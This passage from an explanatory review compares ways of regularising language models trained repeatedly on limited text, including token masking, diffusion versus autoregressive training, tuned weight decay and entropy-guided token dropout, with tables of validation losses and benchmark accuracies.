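| Ni and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | Helped at 10%, trailed diffusion |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3 billion | 0.2 | Helped, matched diffusion |

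Model size explains part of the pattern. Gao and colleagues' model had the fewest weights per token and so the least capacity to memorise, which probably helped mild regularisation stop the overfitting. This may also be why 10% attention dropout was enough for them, while 25% was not enough for Prabhudesai and colleagues. But model size can't explain the disagreement over masking, because Chen and colleagues trained a model of almost the same size on even less text and lowered the loss by 0.105 with 15% masking.

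The masking method is a more likely cause. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid a token by setting the attention paid to it to zero in every layer, which removes its position from all later predictions. A mask symbol or a blanked input leaves the position in place, so it can still collect information from earlier tokens and pass it on, and the network gets some sign that a token is missing. None of these four studies compared the two methods directly, so this is a guess.

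The rates are also hard to compare directly. Gao and colleagues found that a token-dropout ratio of 0.1 was too weak and that higher ratios, up to 1.0, worked better, whereas Ni and colleagues found 10% best and saw collapse at high rates. But a ratio of 1.0 in Gao and colleagues' experiment means that a new rate between 0 and 1 was drawn for each text, so a tenth of the texts have less than 10% of their tokens hidden. With a fixed rate of 90%, the network never trains on a nearly clean text, although it receives only clean text in use.

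Ni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to two features of diffusion besides the larger number of views. It learns to predict tokens in any order, and it uses far more computation on each text. The success of the 16 orderings supports the first explanation. Gao and colleagues' result is evidence against both, because their model with corrupted inputs predicted only from left to right.

The studies also measured different things. Ni and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights for 64 epochs and found that benchmark accuracy kept improving after the validation loss had begun to rise. The loss rose on both right and wrong answers, but it rose faster on the wrong ones, and a multiple-choice test depends only on which answer has the lowest loss. Similarly, the tea drinker's model has a very high loss when it gives "tea" a probability of 0.99 and "coffee" 0.01, but it still ranks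 "tea" above "coffee". Judging by validation loss can therefore lead to rejecting a model whose benchmark scores are still rising.

### Stronger weight decay closes most of the gap

For their autoregressive baselines, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used a default weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found up to 30 times too small for large models trained on little text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned the weight decay and repeated the comparison between autoregressive and diffusion models on 100 million tokens. They also tested an autoregressive model with an added loss on masked copies of the text. The table gives validation losses by number of weights.

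| Training | 140 million | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay and masked copies | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

At the usual weight decay, the diffusion models' loss was 0.14 to 0.30 lower than the autoregressive models'. With strong weight decay, diffusion no longer had the lower loss at any size. The autoregressive lead in the table may not be real, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss and the diffusion models used a weight decay tuned for autoregressive models. Still, most of the advantage credited to random masks disappeared once the autoregressive baseline was properly regularised.

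Masking kept a smaller benefit of its own. Xu and colleagues trained on

$$\mathcal{L}(x)+0.4\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is a copy of the text with a random share of its tokens masked, between 0 and 50%. Both terms use the original next tokens. Clean text keeps 71% of the weight, which limits any harm from unrealistic prefixes, but each step needs a second pass through the network.

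The average reduction in loss over five runs grew from 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights to about 0.03 for the largest model, which had 1.4 billion. Masking also lowered the loss on computer code at all five sizes. The models already used tuned weight decay and a dropout rate of 0.1, so in this setting augmentation and explicit penalties complement each other. The improvement in accuracy is less convincing. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, but guessing would score 50%.

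Xu and colleagues also estimated that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, training on masked copies was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. This is an extrapolation, because it compares the limits of fitted curves for infinitely large models. It is much lower than the factor of about four that strong augmentation reached on small image datasets.

The benefit of noise in text probably shrinks as the corpus grows, as it did with images. *Noise Your Prompt* (2026) adds noise to the prompt of a diffusion model that works with continuous numbers instead of masks. On 191,000 training samples, this lowered the validation loss even compared with a model with a dropout rate of 0.4, but on larger datasets it had no significant advantage as a regulariser.

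### Masking only the predictable tokens

Uniform masking is equally likely to hide "of" and "France", although hiding "of" loses no information and hiding "France" removes information the model needs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, mask only tokens that are easy to predict. They calculate the entropy of the original model's prediction at each position, which is low when the model is nearly certain, and allow masking only in the half of the tokens with the lowest entropy. The masking rate varies at random up to a limit that starts near zero and rises around the point where a model trained without masking begins to overfit.

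Wang and colleagues tested this on continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains further on a specialised subject. They mixed 20 million tokens of mathematics with fresh general text, which they left uncorrupted. The smallest model trained on the mathematics about 90 times. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No token dropout | Uniform token dropout | Entropy-guided |
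|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 44.52% | 44.78% | 45.54% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 54.06% | 54.06% | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 50.64% | 51.14% | 51.76% |

The gains are about one point, and Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run by its benchmark score, which slightly inflates every method's result. On programming tasks, uniform dropout scored 32.90%, nearly the same as the guided version's 32.97%, while the plain model scored 29.00%.

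They attribute the gain to less redundant training on predictable tokens, which the method masks. However, the method as they define it hides a token only from later predictions, so the model is still trained to predict that token. The example of "of" and "France" suggests a simpler reason, which is that hiding a predictable token removes little information, so the original next token remains a good target.

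They also varied the highest masking rate on the smallest model.

| Highest masking rate | Lowest validation loss | Epoch of lowest loss | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.704 | 25 | 44.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.692 | 50 | 44.86% |
| 0.1 | 0.689 | 50 | 44.94% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 100 | 43.80% |
| 0.4 | 0.670 | Over 125 | 42.68% |

More masking always lowered the loss and delayed overfitting, but accuracy peaked at a masking rate of 0.1 and then fell below that of the plain model. Ni and colleagues had seen the opposite, with accuracy rising while the loss got worse. The loss averages over every token, but the answer to a mathematics problem can depend on a single number, so loss and accuracy need not improve together.
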